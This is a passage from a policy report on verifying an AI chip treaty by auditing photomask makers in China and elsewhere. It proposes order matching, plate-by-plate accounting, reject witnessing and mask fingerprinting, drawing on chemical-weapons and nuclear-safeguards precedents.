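Closing the gap would take years even with enough money. Longtu reports that only a few companies, such as JEOL and NuFlare in Japan, make the electron-beam writers it needs. Delivery takes 12 to 18 months, and installation and tuning bring the total to more than two years. Chipmakers then take 18 to 24 months or longer to approve a supplier at these nodes. If Longtu orders its machines in 2026, it is unlikely to sell many 28nm masks before about 2030.

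Newway Photomask, also called Luwei, is further from AI chips than its size suggests. Most of its recent investment is in masks for display screens. Newway's reply to the exchange, *审核问询函的回复报告* (2026), describes two chip-mask lines that cover "130nm and above". In Chinese filings this means 130nm and coarser, so reading it as "more advanced" would put Newway in the wrong half of the register. Newway is also building a 2 billion yuan plant in Xiamen, where all eleven planned lines are for display masks. It has bought most of the mask writers for the first phase from Mycronic in Sweden and Heidelberg Instruments in Germany.

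An inspector should also look at Newway's investments. Newway has committed 199 million yuan to a 200 million yuan fund that invests in the mask industry and its suppliers and customers, and had paid in about 176 million by the end of September 2025. A company backed by the fund could be working on finer nodes than Newway itself.

Qingyi, a larger display-mask maker, is also moving into chips. Its competitor Newway reports that Qingyi raised 1.2 billion yuan in 2025, half of it for the first phase of a "high-end" chip-mask plant, but doesn't specify the node. Guanshi, a newer entrant, has been building a plant in Ningbo for masks between 45nm and 28nm. In May 2026 Longtu, another competitor, described Chinese mask makers as still preparing to enter the 40nm to 28nm market. This suggests that neither Qingyi nor Guanshi was yet selling such masks in volume, though they could have been supplying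 samples or small orders.

### Plants with foreign owners

Chinese fabs make 28nm chips in large numbers, but Longtu says the country has long depended on foreign-owned makers for masks between 40nm and 28nm, and that very few domestic companies can produce finer ones in volume. SMIC's mask shop is presumably one of the few.

The most likely foreign-owned source is the Xiamen joint venture of Photronics and DNP, in which Photronics holds a narrow majority. Photronics' other Chinese plant, in Hefei, makes display masks. Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai that could supply masks for some of the coarser layers. Longtu does not break down the foreign-owned share by company, so the Xiamen plant's portion is a guess. Photronics and DNP know how to make masks finer than 28nm, so the main obstacle to making masks for 7nm-class critical layers in Xiamen is probably legal. An American-controlled plant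 that made them for SMIC would risk breaking US export rules.

The joint venture is the most useful mask shop in China for a verifier, because its parent companies are in the United States and Japan and should hold accounts, machine records and perhaps production data that a Chinese authority could not alter. If a Chinese buyer took over the plant, the verifier would lose that second set of records, but the machines would remain. A treaty should therefore require notice when a capable mask shop changes owners.

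| Maker | Finest chip masks in volume | In testing or planned | How well documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 14nm in 2020, 7nm-class now | not disclosed | 14nm from SMIC's prospectus; 7nm inferred from its chips |
| Photronics and DNP, Xiamen | probably 28nm | unclear | inferred from Longtu's account of foreign-owned makers |
| Longtu | 90nm | 65nm in customer tests, 40nm to 28nm planned | Longtu's filings |
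| Newway | 130nm at best | display masks in Xiamen | Newway's filing |
| Qingyi | unclear | "high-end" chip masks | a competitor's filing |
| Guanshi | probably none below 45nm | 45nm to 28nm | weakly |

The merchants near the bottom of the table still matter because most layers in a mask set are coarse, so a hidden fab could get many of its masks from a shop that can't make the hardest ones. Longtu reports that its new Zhuhai plant used only about a third of its writing hours in 2025, while it was starting up, so spare capacity exists. Verifiers can check each shop by comparing its writing hours with its orders.

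### Fabs with no known mask shop

Longtu lists more than a dozen Chinese companies that are building or expanding fabs, most of them at 40nm to 28nm, to show investors that demand for masks will grow. It drew the list from company websites, announcements and brokers' research. Longtu sees these companies as possible customers, but they may not have bought anything from it.

SMIC is on the list, so Longtu evidently hopes to sell it 28nm masks even though SMIC has its own mask shop. Newway names SMIC Ningbo, a chipmaker in which SMIC held a stake in 2020, as a customer for its chip masks. SMIC's fabs and affiliates may therefore get some of their masks from other companies.

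Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry group and has no publicly known mask shop. Longtu lists its new lines at 40nm and 28nm, but there are also reports that it is setting up a 7nm line. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders, but they do not mention masks. The corrections drawn into a mask depend on the process it is used for, and SMIC already knows how to make them for its own processes. The easiest arrangement would therefore be for SMIC's shop to make Hua Hong's first 7nm-class mask sets. If so, SMIC's captive shop is also acting as a merchant, and both companies should have records of the sale.

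Three fabs in Shenzhen, PXW, PST and SwaySure, are harder to classify. Journalists and analysts have linked them to Huawei, partly based on satellite images and company records, and the United States has restricted exports to all three. Longtu's list gives each a process of 28nm or coarser. PXW's figure comes from a provincial government energy review, which put the fab's design capacity at 120,000 wafers a year. PST is already running and can make 40,000 wafers a month. SwaySure plans to make 140,000 a month and concentrates on DRAM, the type of memory used to build high-bandwidth memory for AI chips.

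| Fab | Listed process | What connects it to finer chips | Likely source of masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong | 40nm and 28nm | reported licence for N+2 and N+3 | SMIC for 7nm-class layers (inferred) |
| PXW | 28nm logic | reported link to Huawei | not documented |
| PST | 40nm and 28nm logic | reported link to Huawei | not documented |
| SwaySure | 28nm, mainly DRAM | reported link to Huawei | not documented |

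Where these fabs are likely to get their masks depends on whether their listed processes are accurate. A 28nm logic fab would normally buy its masks, from SMIC or perhaps a foreign-owned plant. A large DRAM maker would normally make its hardest masks itself, so SwaySure should have a mask shop, or plans for one, unless another company has agreed to supply it. A fab making 7nm-class logic would also normally depend on a captive shop. If PXW or PST is making such chips, either SMIC supplies the masks, which would mean sharing its most valuable process knowledge with a possible competitor, or the Huawei group has access to a capable shop that outsiders have not identified. The reported licence to Hua Hong makes the SMIC explanation more plausible, because it suggests the government is willing to order such sharing, but it does not show that SMIC supplies the Shenzhen fabs.

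Inspectors could also use mask records to check whether a fab is running the process it declared. A mask set for something like N+3 would have around twice as many masks as a 28nm set, including groups of masks that print and cut the same layer. An inspector at PXW could notice the difference by counting the masks for each product, without seeing any circuit patterns. The fab could try to hide the extra masks, so the inspector would also want a count from the mask shop.

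### When the capable shops belong to the inspected state

On present evidence, SMIC's mask shop is the only one in China that probably makes masks for 7nm-class critical layers in volume. The Photronics and DNP plant in Xiamen might have the skill or could acquire it, but there is no evidence that it makes such masks. Longtu, Newway, Qingyi and Guanshi almost certainly cannot make them today. An unidentified shop may be serving Huawei, but Chinese merchant mask makers lag so far behind that one of them is less likely to be secretly running it.

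Matching records from a mask maker and a fab are weaker evidence when both answer to the same government. If an American merchant mask maker's shipping log matches a Taiwanese fab's receipts, the two companies could hide a mask set only by falsifying their records in the same way, and they answer to different governments. SMIC's mask shop and a hidden fab would both answer to the Chinese government. A government that can order SMIC to license its best process to a rival can presumably also order it to falsify its mask records to match the fab's.

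The verifier would need evidence from outside the state's control. Foreign makers of mask writers, inspection machines and blanks can report what they delivered to SMIC, which gives an independent estimate of how many masks its shop could produce. That evidence will weaken as China replaces imported equipment with its own. Inspectors inside the shop would be a more durable safeguard, because they could count blanks going in and finished masks coming out without relying on the company's books. Having so few capable shops also helps, since a small permanent team could cover one shop far more easily than every Chinese fab that might be able to use its masks.

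Routine monitoring would have to include access to SMIC's mask shop from the start, because China could veto a challenge inspection under the draft treaty. A verifier who waited until the shop looked suspicious might never get in. The United States could also veto a challenge inspection of Intel's mask shops, and China could reasonably demand the same routine access there. Both governments therefore have a reason to agree on an inspection method that does not expose the mask patterns.

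## Checking the companies that sell masks

Merchants are easier to check than captive shops because they are separate companies from the fabs they supply and cannot make a mask without learning a lot about who will use it. An inspectorate could base most of an audit on records that merchants already keep.

### What a merchant learns from an order

Customers ordering masks typically send design data, the materials they want, delivery dates and billing details, according to the Photronics patent *Rule based system and method for automatically generating photomask orders* (Croke and Ridgway, 2005). The merchant can count the layers in the design data and work out the node, even if the customer has not stated it, by measuring the finest lines.

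The merchant also needs to know what type of exposure machine the fab uses. Croke and Ridgway point out that two production lines making the same chip may need masks with different sizing, orientation and scaling because their exposure machines differ. An advanced mask is therefore made for a particular type of machine, and an inspector can check whether the fab named on the order has that type.

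SEMI's *Specification of Data Structures for Photomask Orders* sets out a common file format for customers to place orders and for mask makers to return measurements and qualification data. SEMI now lists the standard as inactive, though still valid for use. Croke and Ridgway complained that many chipmakers found it too complicated and sent disorganized, incomplete data, so the merchant had to ask for the missing parts and reformat everything. An auditor would probably be better off using the merchant's reformatted records than the customer's original files.

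Simple orders contain much less information. Rochester Institute of Technology's *Maskmaking Order Request* (2020), the form for a university workshop, identifies the customer by name, company, project code and email address, so a person could fill in those fields without naming a fab. That is fine for research, but a treaty would have to require the fab's name on orders for advanced masks.

Before a mask maker begins regularly supplying a customer, it goes through qualification, which leaves records at both companies. Sales terms can also be informative. Photronics often agrees with a customer to receive a set percentage of that customer's mask orders, so its sales staff have some idea how much work goes to other suppliers. An inspector could use the percentage to check whether a fab has named all its mask suppliers.

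Merchants already have a legal reason to know their customers. US export rules can bar Photronics' plants, both American and foreign, from making or delivering masks for restricted companies. Schneier on Security's *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, an August 2025 essay, argues that American chip companies screen customers badly and should audit their customers and their customers' customers, as banks do. The essay is about finished chips, which can pass through many resellers. A mask set normally goes to one fab, so a merchant would have a much shorter chain to follow.

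### The audit in order

An audit of merchants could have five steps:

1. The merchant declares every order for chips at 28nm or below. Each entry gives the customer, the fab, the node, the number of layers, the number on each plate, the plant that writes it and the delivery address, but no patterns. The node of the chip should decide what counts. If the fineness of each mask decided it, the coarse layers of an advanced chip would drop out of the declaration.
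2. The inspectorate matches each set to a declared fab. The fab confirms the order, and inspectors check that it has qualified the merchant and owns the machines for which the masks are made.
3. Inspectors trace the deliveries. The merchant's shipping record, the carrier's record and the fab's receipt should all list the same plates.
4. Inspectors visit the merchant and the fab to check a sample of sets against their entries.
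5. The inspectorate compares repeat orders with the products the fab has declared. A fab that orders more copies of a mask than its machines and wafer output can explain may be passing some of them on.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement under which states would notify an international organisation of the location and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip and of the machines that make them. The same register could also cover masks.

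Mask makers and fabs already do much of the tracing for commercial reasons. Toppan Photomasks' *Order Support*, a page from before the company became Tekscend, advertises online tools that let customers place orders and track their masks through its factories worldwide. Fabs also have procedures for handling masks. Hua Hong Semiconductor's *Site Security Target* (2025), written for a French security evaluation of two fabs in Wuxi, covers how they receive and scrap masks. Masks travel in durable plastic containers called compacts, to which an inspectorate could attach a numbered seal.

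The sample in step 4 could not replace the matching in step 2. If inspectors opened one mask set in ten at random, they would miss a single false order 90% of the time. If there were three false orders, they would miss all of them about 73% of the time. Matching therefore has to cover every order, and sampling tests whether the declarations are true.

### Photronics as an example

Photronics sold masks to about 636 customers in the year to October 2025. Its three largest customers accounted for 16%, 13% and 8% of revenue, and its top five for half. The other 631 therefore spent about $670,000 each on average. At the 2016 prices quoted by AMD's technology chief, a 28nm set costs three times that much and a 7nm set about twelve times. An unfamiliar small company that bought a whole advanced set would stand out in the accounts.

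A false order would be harder to notice in a large account. Customer A spent around $136 million, so one extra 7nm set would add 6% or 7% to its spending. Swings of that size are ordinary, since Customer C's share of revenue fell from 13% to 8% in two years. The inspectorate should worry at least as much about a declared chipmaker ordering on behalf of a hidden fab as about an unknown customer. Inspectors could catch such an order only by comparing it with the chipmaker's declared products.

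The 28nm threshold removes most of Photronics' business from the audit:

| Photronics' sales, year to October 2025 | Revenue | Share | Covered by the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display masks | $234.2 million | 28% | no |
| Chip masks above 28nm | $376.2 million | 44% | no |
| Chip masks at 28nm and below | $238.9 million | 28% | yes |

At AMD's 2016 price, $238.9 million would buy about 120 complete 28nm sets. Prices at that node have probably fallen since, so 200 may be closer. The number of customers who bought a full set must be lower than either figure, because the largest customers presumably bought many. Customers who bought only a few replacement plates would add to the customer list, but a new fab cannot start with a few plates.

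Two hundred sets a year is about four a week, which a small office could match by hand. If other merchants sell a similar mix, all of them together would produce perhaps 400 to 700 sets a year. But the work is growing. Masks at 28nm and below made up 39% of Photronics' chip-mask revenue in the year to October 2025 and a record 44% in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to StockStory's *Photronics (PLAB) Stock Is Up, What You Need To Know* (2026).

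Some of Photronics' eleven plants need more attention from inspectors than others. The six in Taiwan, China and South Korea earned 78% of revenue, the two in Europe earned 4%, and some plants make only display masks. But Photronics does not publish how much advanced work each plant does, so inspectors would have to ask for a list of the mask writers at each site before deciding where to go.

Customers sometimes allow only 24 hours for the first layers, and an inspectorate could not investigate an order that quickly without holding up legitimate chips. It would have to approve the combination of merchant, fab and product beforehand, during qualification, when nobody is waiting for a delivery. It could then check each order against that approval while the merchant makes the rest of the set. Photronics usually has a backlog of one to two weeks of chip-mask orders, so the inspectorate would have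 about that long. If the order did not match, the merchant would hold back the remaining masks. The fab might have begun its first wafers by then, but it could not finish a chip without the masks for the upper wiring layers.

### How false orders would show

The most obvious way to deceive an honest merchant is to set up a front company that exists only to buy masks for someone else. The front company would have trouble with step 2, which requires it to name a declared fab, because that fab would not recognise the order. It would also have no qualification history there. A merchant should have to report any new customer that orders advanced masks without first ordering test masks, or that asks for delivery to a freight forwarder, even if the paperwork is in order.

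A chip designer that orders masks for an unnamed fab is harder to detect, because some legitimate designers own no fab and buy masks themselves. Photronics counts them among its customers and says its presence abroad helps it serve those that use foundries in Asia. The order could look normal, since it could come from a real company with a real product. But the designer would have had to draw the chip to a particular fab's rules, and the corrections on the masks would suit that fab's process. If the designer named a different, declared fab to the inspectorate, that fab would have no matching product and would never receive the masks. Merchants should be required to deliver masks only to the fab, even when the designer buys them.

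The first two cases assume an honest merchant. If the inspected state controls the merchant, it can make the merchant's records agree with whatever the fab reports, as it could with a state-controlled captive shop. The inspectorate would then need foreign suppliers' records and would have to count plates on site, as with SMIC. Photronics, for instance, buys its blanks mainly from Japanese and South Korean suppliers. Control of a merchant can also change. Photronics warns its investors that the Chinese government could expropriate its plants in China, and the contract for its Xiamen joint venture lets the Japanese partner buy Photronics out in some circumstances.

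The last case is a merchant in a state that has not joined the agreement. It owes the inspectorate no declarations, and a mask set is small enough to cross a border in ordinary freight. Members could still make sales of machines, spare parts and blanks conditional on the merchant reporting its advanced orders. Photronics reports waiting twelve months or longer for some writing and inspection machines, so an uncooperative merchant could not quickly replace a supplier that refused to sell to it. Scher and Thiergart describe shared export controls of this kind, in which buyers in listed countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. They caution that such an arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

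Recruiting merchants directly may be more effective because there are few of them. Photronics names nine competitors, several of which mainly make display masks. If the United States, China, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the European states with mask plants all took part, few if any merchants that can now make critical layers at 28nm would be outside the treaty.

The audit would probably miss coarse masks that a hidden fab bought from merchants working only above 28nm, since those merchants would have nothing to declare. It would still find the masks for the critical layers, and because these would be only part of a set, the inspectorate could ask the customer where the rest came from.

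### Trade secrets

Merchants would object that they have to keep their customers' layouts confidential. Photronics, for example, has non-disclosure agreements with its employees, customers and suppliers. Customers who thought inspectors could leak a design to a rival might make their masks in-house instead, where a verifier would find them harder to check.

The first four audit steps can mostly avoid layouts. They need names, nodes, counts, plate numbers and addresses. This information is less sensitive than a layout, but a list of who ordered masks, at which node and when, would be a good guide to which chips are about to appear, so the inspectorate would have to guard its register as carefully as merchants guard designs.

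The inspectorate could also collect less information. The merchant and the fab could each put their list of plate numbers through the same one-way function, which turns a file into a short code that nobody can use to recover the file. If the two codes matched, the inspectorate would learn only that the lists were the same. If they differed, it would ask to see the lists. This protects secrets well but does not help if the merchant and the fab are lying together, so inspectors would still have to check some entries at random.

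It is harder to tell whether a set is for an AI chip without seeing the pattern. One rough test is to count the copies of the chip on each mask. A large AI processor such as Nvidia's H100 nearly fills the area that one exposure can print, while a phone processor is small enough for several copies to fit. An inspector could count the copies at low magnification on the merchant's own equipment, with no image leaving the building. The test would miss the AI processors that some companies assemble from several small chips, and someone the customer trusts would need to look more closely at doubtful cases.

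Neutral auditors of this kind already work in mask shops. BSI (2023), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, certified the security of the Dresden mask maker that Tekscend and GlobalFoundries jointly own, after an evaluation by a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. In the same month, BSI (2023) certified Photronics' plant in Cheonan, South Korea, at Samsung's request, covering mask making and the destruction of rejected plates. BSI (2025) certified a site at Hwaseong where Samsung makes its own masks and wafers. The *Management System Certificate* (2025) from DNV, a commercial certifier, confirms that Photronics' main research plant in Boise meets an international standard for information security.

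These precedents are good evidence that mask makers, including a captive one, will let outside experts examine sensitive sites, and that customers will accept it. They are weaker evidence that merchants would accept a treaty audit. Samsung asked for the Cheonan certificate because it wanted its designs protected. A treaty auditor would also ask about every other customer, and those customers would gain nothing commercially from the audit. The German certificates cover how a site protects and delivers its products, and the auditors had no reason to ask whether a customer's fab was declared.

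*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) also recommends neutral verification authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing. It focuses mainly on whether chips have been tampered with and calls for the strictest checks on the most critical chips. A mask audit with a node threshold follows the same principle.

### The chemical weapons precedent

The closest working model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and also regulates civilian industry, because ordinary factories make and use chemicals that could go into weapons. It lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, generally more than 200 tonnes a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons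 (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces it.

The system begins with companies reporting to their own governments. In Britain, industry, universities and government bodies submit the information, and the state compiles it for the OPCW (UK government, *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, 2025). Governments report the previous year's activity by the end of March, and before each year starts they report what they expect their plants to do. For plants handling Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, the deadline for declaring 2026 plans was 1 November 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

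The OPCW checks the declarations and sends inspectors to declared sites to verify them. Diplomat Magazine gives an older figure of 241 industry inspections a year, across more than 80 countries with relevant plants. About 100 international staff do the enforcement work, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which proposes an AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW.

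A mask regime could copy much of this, especially the advance declaration. If every fab had to list its planned products for the coming year, inspectors could check the merchants' incoming orders against the lists. The convention has also shown that thousands of private companies will put up with reporting and inspection for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider its cooperation with industry the part most worth imitating.

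The OPCW's timetable for declarations would be too slow for masks. A company that made a listed chemical in January 2025 may have appeared in a declaration only at the end of March 2026, nearly fifteen months later. Some declarations come even later. The OPCW (2026) counted 66 countries that had something to declare and met the deadline, but more than 80 have relevant plants, so a dozen or more were probably late. In fifteen months, a hidden fab could receive its masks and make enough chips to break the draft treaty's limit, so merchants would have to report orders as they arrived.

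The convention can ignore small producers of most chemicals because a military stockpile takes tonnes, and it can inspect a fraction of plants each year because a violation of that size is likely to leave traces. A mask regime cannot have a minimum quantity, because a hidden fab might need only one mask set. However, it can track plates by item accounting, which would be impossible for molecules.

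Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why arms control is an imperfect model for AI. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, while the same computers can train medical models or cyberweapons. Inspectors earn a fraction of what AI engineers do. And chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, whereas AI changes every year or two. The last two problems matter less for masks. Mask engineers are presumably cheaper to hire than AI researchers, and a rule covering everything at 28nm and below already covers each finer node. The first problem remains, because a merchant can receive an honest order for a phone chip and a falsely declared order for an AI chip at the same node.

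The greatest weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention is that it depends on states to declare their own sites. Syria joined in 2013, and inspectors were still looking for the rest of its programme more than a decade later. The OPCW (2026) reported that it had visited 20 locations there since March 2025 and that at least two might be places Syria should have declared. In January 2026, after the old government had fallen, the new one handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

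Masks have an advantage here because a sale involves a second party, which may be in another country. Syria could omit a site from its list without leaving a gap in anyone else's accounts, but a state that omitted a fab would also need the merchant to omit the order. This only helps if merchants report directly to the inspectorate, with a copy to their government. If reports go through the government first, as under the convention, the government could remove an entry before anyone else saw it.

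The convention allows any member to demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not used such powers against violators with a great-power patron. They suggest automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the data leads to an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. An unmatched mask set would make a good trigger. The inspectorate could define in advance what counts as unmatched and how many days the merchant and customer have to explain it. If they failed to do so, an inspection would follow without a vote that the United States or China could veto.

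## Checking a chipmaker's declared mask shop

A chipmaker that makes its own masks has no customer to invoice, so inspectors cannot compare two companies' accounts as they would for a merchant mask maker. They have to count plates inside the shop instead. Every blank plate that arrives should be accounted for as a mask in a declared fab, as scrap, or as a plate still in the building.

### Following a plate through the shop

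The count starts when blanks arrive, because this is usually the only step that leaves a record at an outside company. Inspectors compare the delivery with the supplier's shipping record and number each plate. Finished masks often have a barcode. Photronics' *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, a product page, mentions leaving the barcode and title in high-contrast chrome. But the shop makes the barcode and title along with the pattern, so a blank would need its own mark, perhaps engraved on the edge. Inspectors could also record the tiny flaws in each plate, which would be very hard to copy onto another.

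Next, inspectors compare the mask writers' logs with the finished masks. They have to match each job to a numbered plate, because some masks, such as phase-shift masks, go through a writer twice. Total writing hours are too crude a check, because a shop could easily lose as much time to maintenance as it takes to write a mask set. Around 2020, electron-beam writers took roughly 9 to 12 hours per mask on average, so a set with 30 electron-beam masks would occupy one writer for 11 to 15 days, or 3% to 4% of the year. The shop also controls its own logs, so inspectors would want a separate count of the plates that enter and leave each writer.

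Some mask shops have linked plates to jobs to prevent their own errors. *Photomask automation improvement to eliminate manufacturing errors* (Watts, Huang and colleagues, 2006) describes how IBM's mask shop automatically tied each blank to the part number of the mask it would become. In industry surveys, manufacturing and administrative errors had accounted for a significant share of failed masks, and IBM's automation eliminated nearly all such errors in its shop. An automated shop would therefore have few innocent explanations for a missing plate. Inspectors could expect more false alarms in a shop that kept records by hand.

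Inspectors then watch the shop destroy its rejects, and they match each good mask to a declared design. The chipmaker could give the inspectorate a short code computed from each layer's design data, using the kind of one-way function that could protect a merchant's lists. Inspectors could check that the shop's inspection machine had loaded a design file that produces the same code, and then see only whether the mask passed. Occasionally, they could insert a plate they knew did not match, to check that the machine failed it.

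Test masks complicate this step. Captive shops develop masks alongside new processes, so some of their masks match no product. The chipmaker would have to declare these separately and name the development line that will use them. Inspectors should look into any group of test masks that together cover all the layers of one chip.

Finally, inspectors look for the mask in the fab named in the declaration. Chipmakers have long wanted to track masks this closely themselves. *A universal mask management relational database* (Morey-Chaisemartin, 2009) describes a database that follows each mask from its design data through the mask shop to the production line. *Mechanism for inter-fab mask process management* (Kuo, 2005), a TSMC patent application, describes a central system that sends a notice whenever the company creates, scraps, rejects or lends a mask, or transfers one to another fab. The receiving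 fab confirms that the mask has arrived, and some notices also go to the customer. An inspectorate could ask to receive the same notices. The application suggests that a large chipmaker would find such a system useful, but it doesn't prove that TSMC runs one.

### Why rejects need the closest check

Suppose a captive shop writes 10,000 plates a year and rejects 5% of them, or 500. That rate is close to normal, since about 94% of the industry's masks were usable in 2019. A set of 80 masks would equal 0.8% of the shop's output but 16% of its rejects. A good mask sent to a declared fab has to turn up there, but nobody expects to see a reject again. The easiest way to hide a set would therefore be to record 80 good masks as scrap.

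| Plates in one year | Honest year | Year with a diverted set |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered to declared fabs | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Recorded as rejects | 500 | 500 |
| Actually destroyed | 500 | 420 |
| Missing | 0 | 80 |

The first three rows are the same in both years, so checking the totals would not expose the diversion. The reject rate would not expose it either, because the shop had a better yield than usual in the second year and used the difference to hide the set. Even if recorded rejects had risen by 80, inspectors could not have been sure that anything was wrong, because yields change as processes mature. The eBeam Initiative (2020), an industry forum that surveyed ten captive and merchant mask makers, put the yield of EUV masks at 91%, up from 74% a year earlier.

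Inspectors could instead pick entries at random and ask to see each plate or its remains. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing masks, they would have to check about 370 entries if they picked from all 10,000, or 17 if they picked only from the rejects.

With 500 rejects a year, or about ten a week, inspectors can witness the destruction of every one. This also guards against a shop that takes a mask set slowly. Taking a set over four years would require only 20 plates a year, and a yearly sample of 17 rejects would miss all of them about half the time.

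Inspectors should check a mask's number and recorded flaws just before the shop destroys it, because watching the destruction proves little if it is the wrong mask. They should be as careful with genuine rejects. A commercial fab refuses a mask with a small defect because the defect lowers the number of good chips per wafer, but a hidden fab might accept the loss.

Some shops also recycle plates. Photronics has a programme to reuse the quartz from masks for less critical applications, with the customer's approval. In a monitored shop, a recycled plate should keep the same number for life, and inspectors should watch the shop strip off the old pattern. Otherwise the shop could record a plate as scrap and then reuse it as a blank that no supplier had delivered.

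### Items, bulk material and the significant quantity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, has decades of practice with this kind of accounting. Its safeguards glossary distinguishes material in item form, such as individually identifiable fuel assemblies, from bulk material, such as powder, liquid or gas. Where all the material is in item form, inspectors count and identify the items and check them for tampering, but they have to measure bulk material.

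At both kinds of plant, inspectors add what came in to the opening stock, then subtract what went out and what is left at the end. The IAEA calls the remainder "material unaccounted for". With items it should be zero, and any other result requires an investigation. With bulk material some remainder is normal, because no measurement is exact. For a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, the glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1%, which would be 80 kilograms a year if the plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year.

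The agency judges such numbers against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, so the uncertainty at the plant above would be ten times the significant quantity.

A mask shop is much easier to account for because it never mixes or divides plates. Writing and etching change what is on a plate, and a broken plate leaves pieces. If the shop in the example began and ended the year with 600 blanks, its sum would be 600 + 10,000 − 9,500 − 500 − 600 = 0. If inspectors had seen only 420 rejects destroyed, the remainder would be 80 plates.

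One complete mask set is the natural counterpart to the significant quantity. A fab needs the whole set to finish a chip, and can print thousands of wafers with it. In one respect a missing set is worse than 8 kilograms of missing plutonium, because a state would need more plutonium for a second bomb, while a hidden fab could keep using the same masks. A threshold higher than one set would therefore be hard to justify.

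An inspectorate should treat the critical-layer masks of one chip, perhaps 20 to 30 plates, as seriously as a whole set, because a hidden fab could buy its coarse masks from merchants outside the audit and take only the critical layers from the captive shop. The IAEA makes a similar allowance for how close material is to use in a weapon. It sets the significant quantity at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms in low-enriched uranium.

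It also matters whether the missing plates are for the same chip. Eighty missing masks from 80 different chips would suggest carelessness, whereas 25 from the critical layers of one AI processor would be an emergency. Inspectors should investigate every missing plate, since the account ought to balance exactly, but they should report the second case to the treaty's governing body the same day.

The IAEA also considers how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb parts, and inspects often enough to detect the diversion before then. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Turning diverted masks into chips takes time too. An advanced wafer spends very roughly a day in the fab for each mask layer, so the first chips from a diverted set of 80 masks would take almost three months. A full monthly count of the shop would leave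 inspectors about two months to act.

### Duplicate sets

Duplicates are the hardest case, because a fab has good reasons to order a second copy of a mask. Masks can break or deteriorate in use. *A reticle quality management strategy in wafer fabs* (Bhattacharyya, Son and colleagues, 2004) describes crystals, or haze, that grow on DUV masks during production even if the masks were clean on arrival. A fab without a spare may have to stop printing a layer while the mask is away for cleaning or repair.

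Fabs also use duplicate masks to print the same layer on several machines at once. *Duplicate Reticles Management System* (Kyaw, Taylor and Fakhoury, 2023) describes how GlobalFoundries began doing this at its Fab 8 in Malta, New York, after receiving duplicates for several products. The fab's software assigns each copy to a different half of the exposure machines and blocks it on the others, so the two copies never end up at the same machine.

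A duplicate mask set would pass every check described so far, because its design and fab are declared and the shop made it openly. The declared fab could then pass the set to a hidden fab making the same chip. The hidden fab would need the same type of exposure machine and, according to *Masks as an Application-Specific Product* (Carlson, 2000), a similar process. A chipmaker that had built its hidden fab as a copy of a declared one would have little trouble meeting these requirements.

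Inspectors should therefore ask for a reason for each duplicate and check it against what happens to the plate:

| Reason for the duplicate | What inspectors should find |
|---|---|
| Spare in case of damage | The plate in a sealed store, with no wafers printed |
| Parallel printing in one fab | Both copies in use on different machines |
| Production at a second declared fab | The plate at that fab, with wafers printed there |
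| Replacement for a worn mask | The old plate, or a record of its witnessed destruction |

Inspectors should be wary of a complete duplicate mask set for a single fab. One DUV mask can in principle print some 7,000 wafers a day, so a fab making 20,000 wafers a month of one chip would use each mask less than a tenth of the time. Masks also spend time in storage, transit and inspection, so fabs like to have copies of the most heavily used ones. But it would be odd for a fab to need a second mask for every coarse layer as well.

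Chipmakers sometimes lend masks between their fabs, so inspectors should count both copies of a mask on the same day. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as a known way to hide a loss. Two copies of a mask have the same pattern, so an inspector could tell them apart only by their identifying numbers and recorded flaws.

Chips from two copies of a mask would also look the same, so inspectors could not ordinarily tell which copy had printed a chip found in an undeclared data center. *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask* (2024), an IBM patent, suggests a way to tell them apart. The mask maker adds bumps of 1 to 50 nanometres to the edges of selected lines. Under a microscope the bumps look like ordinary roughness, and the designer can place them where they do not affect the circuit. They print on the wafer, and a scanner given their locations can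 turn its reading into a signature for that mask.

IBM wanted to let a customer check that a foundry had used the right masks. An inspectorate could instead have the shop give each copy its own signature. If a chip then carried the signature of a spare supposedly under seal, the inspectorate would know which plate to ask about. Because the shop would add the bumps itself, inspectors would have to scan test wafers from each copy before relying on them. Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique gives enough protection for chip manufacturing as a whole, so fingerprints would supplement counting.

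Old mask sets need as much attention as spares, because a chipmaker that stops making a chip still has a complete set of masks that it knows will work. Inspectors should watch the shop destroy the set, or seal it if the chipmaker expects to need it again.

### Protecting designs during an inspection

Secrecy is a much stronger objection to inspecting a captive shop than a merchant, where inspectors could do most of their work from order records. In a captive shop, inspectors would be close to the masks themselves, perhaps including those for a process the owner has not announced.

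An IAEA rule could solve much of the secrecy problem. A state can ask the agency to draw a special accounting area around a process step that involves commercial secrets. Inspectors track what crosses the boundary without needing to see what happens inside. In a mask shop, the boundary could enclose data preparation and the mask-writing machines. Inspectors would check plate numbers at the door against the logs and would not need to see a screen or a pattern.

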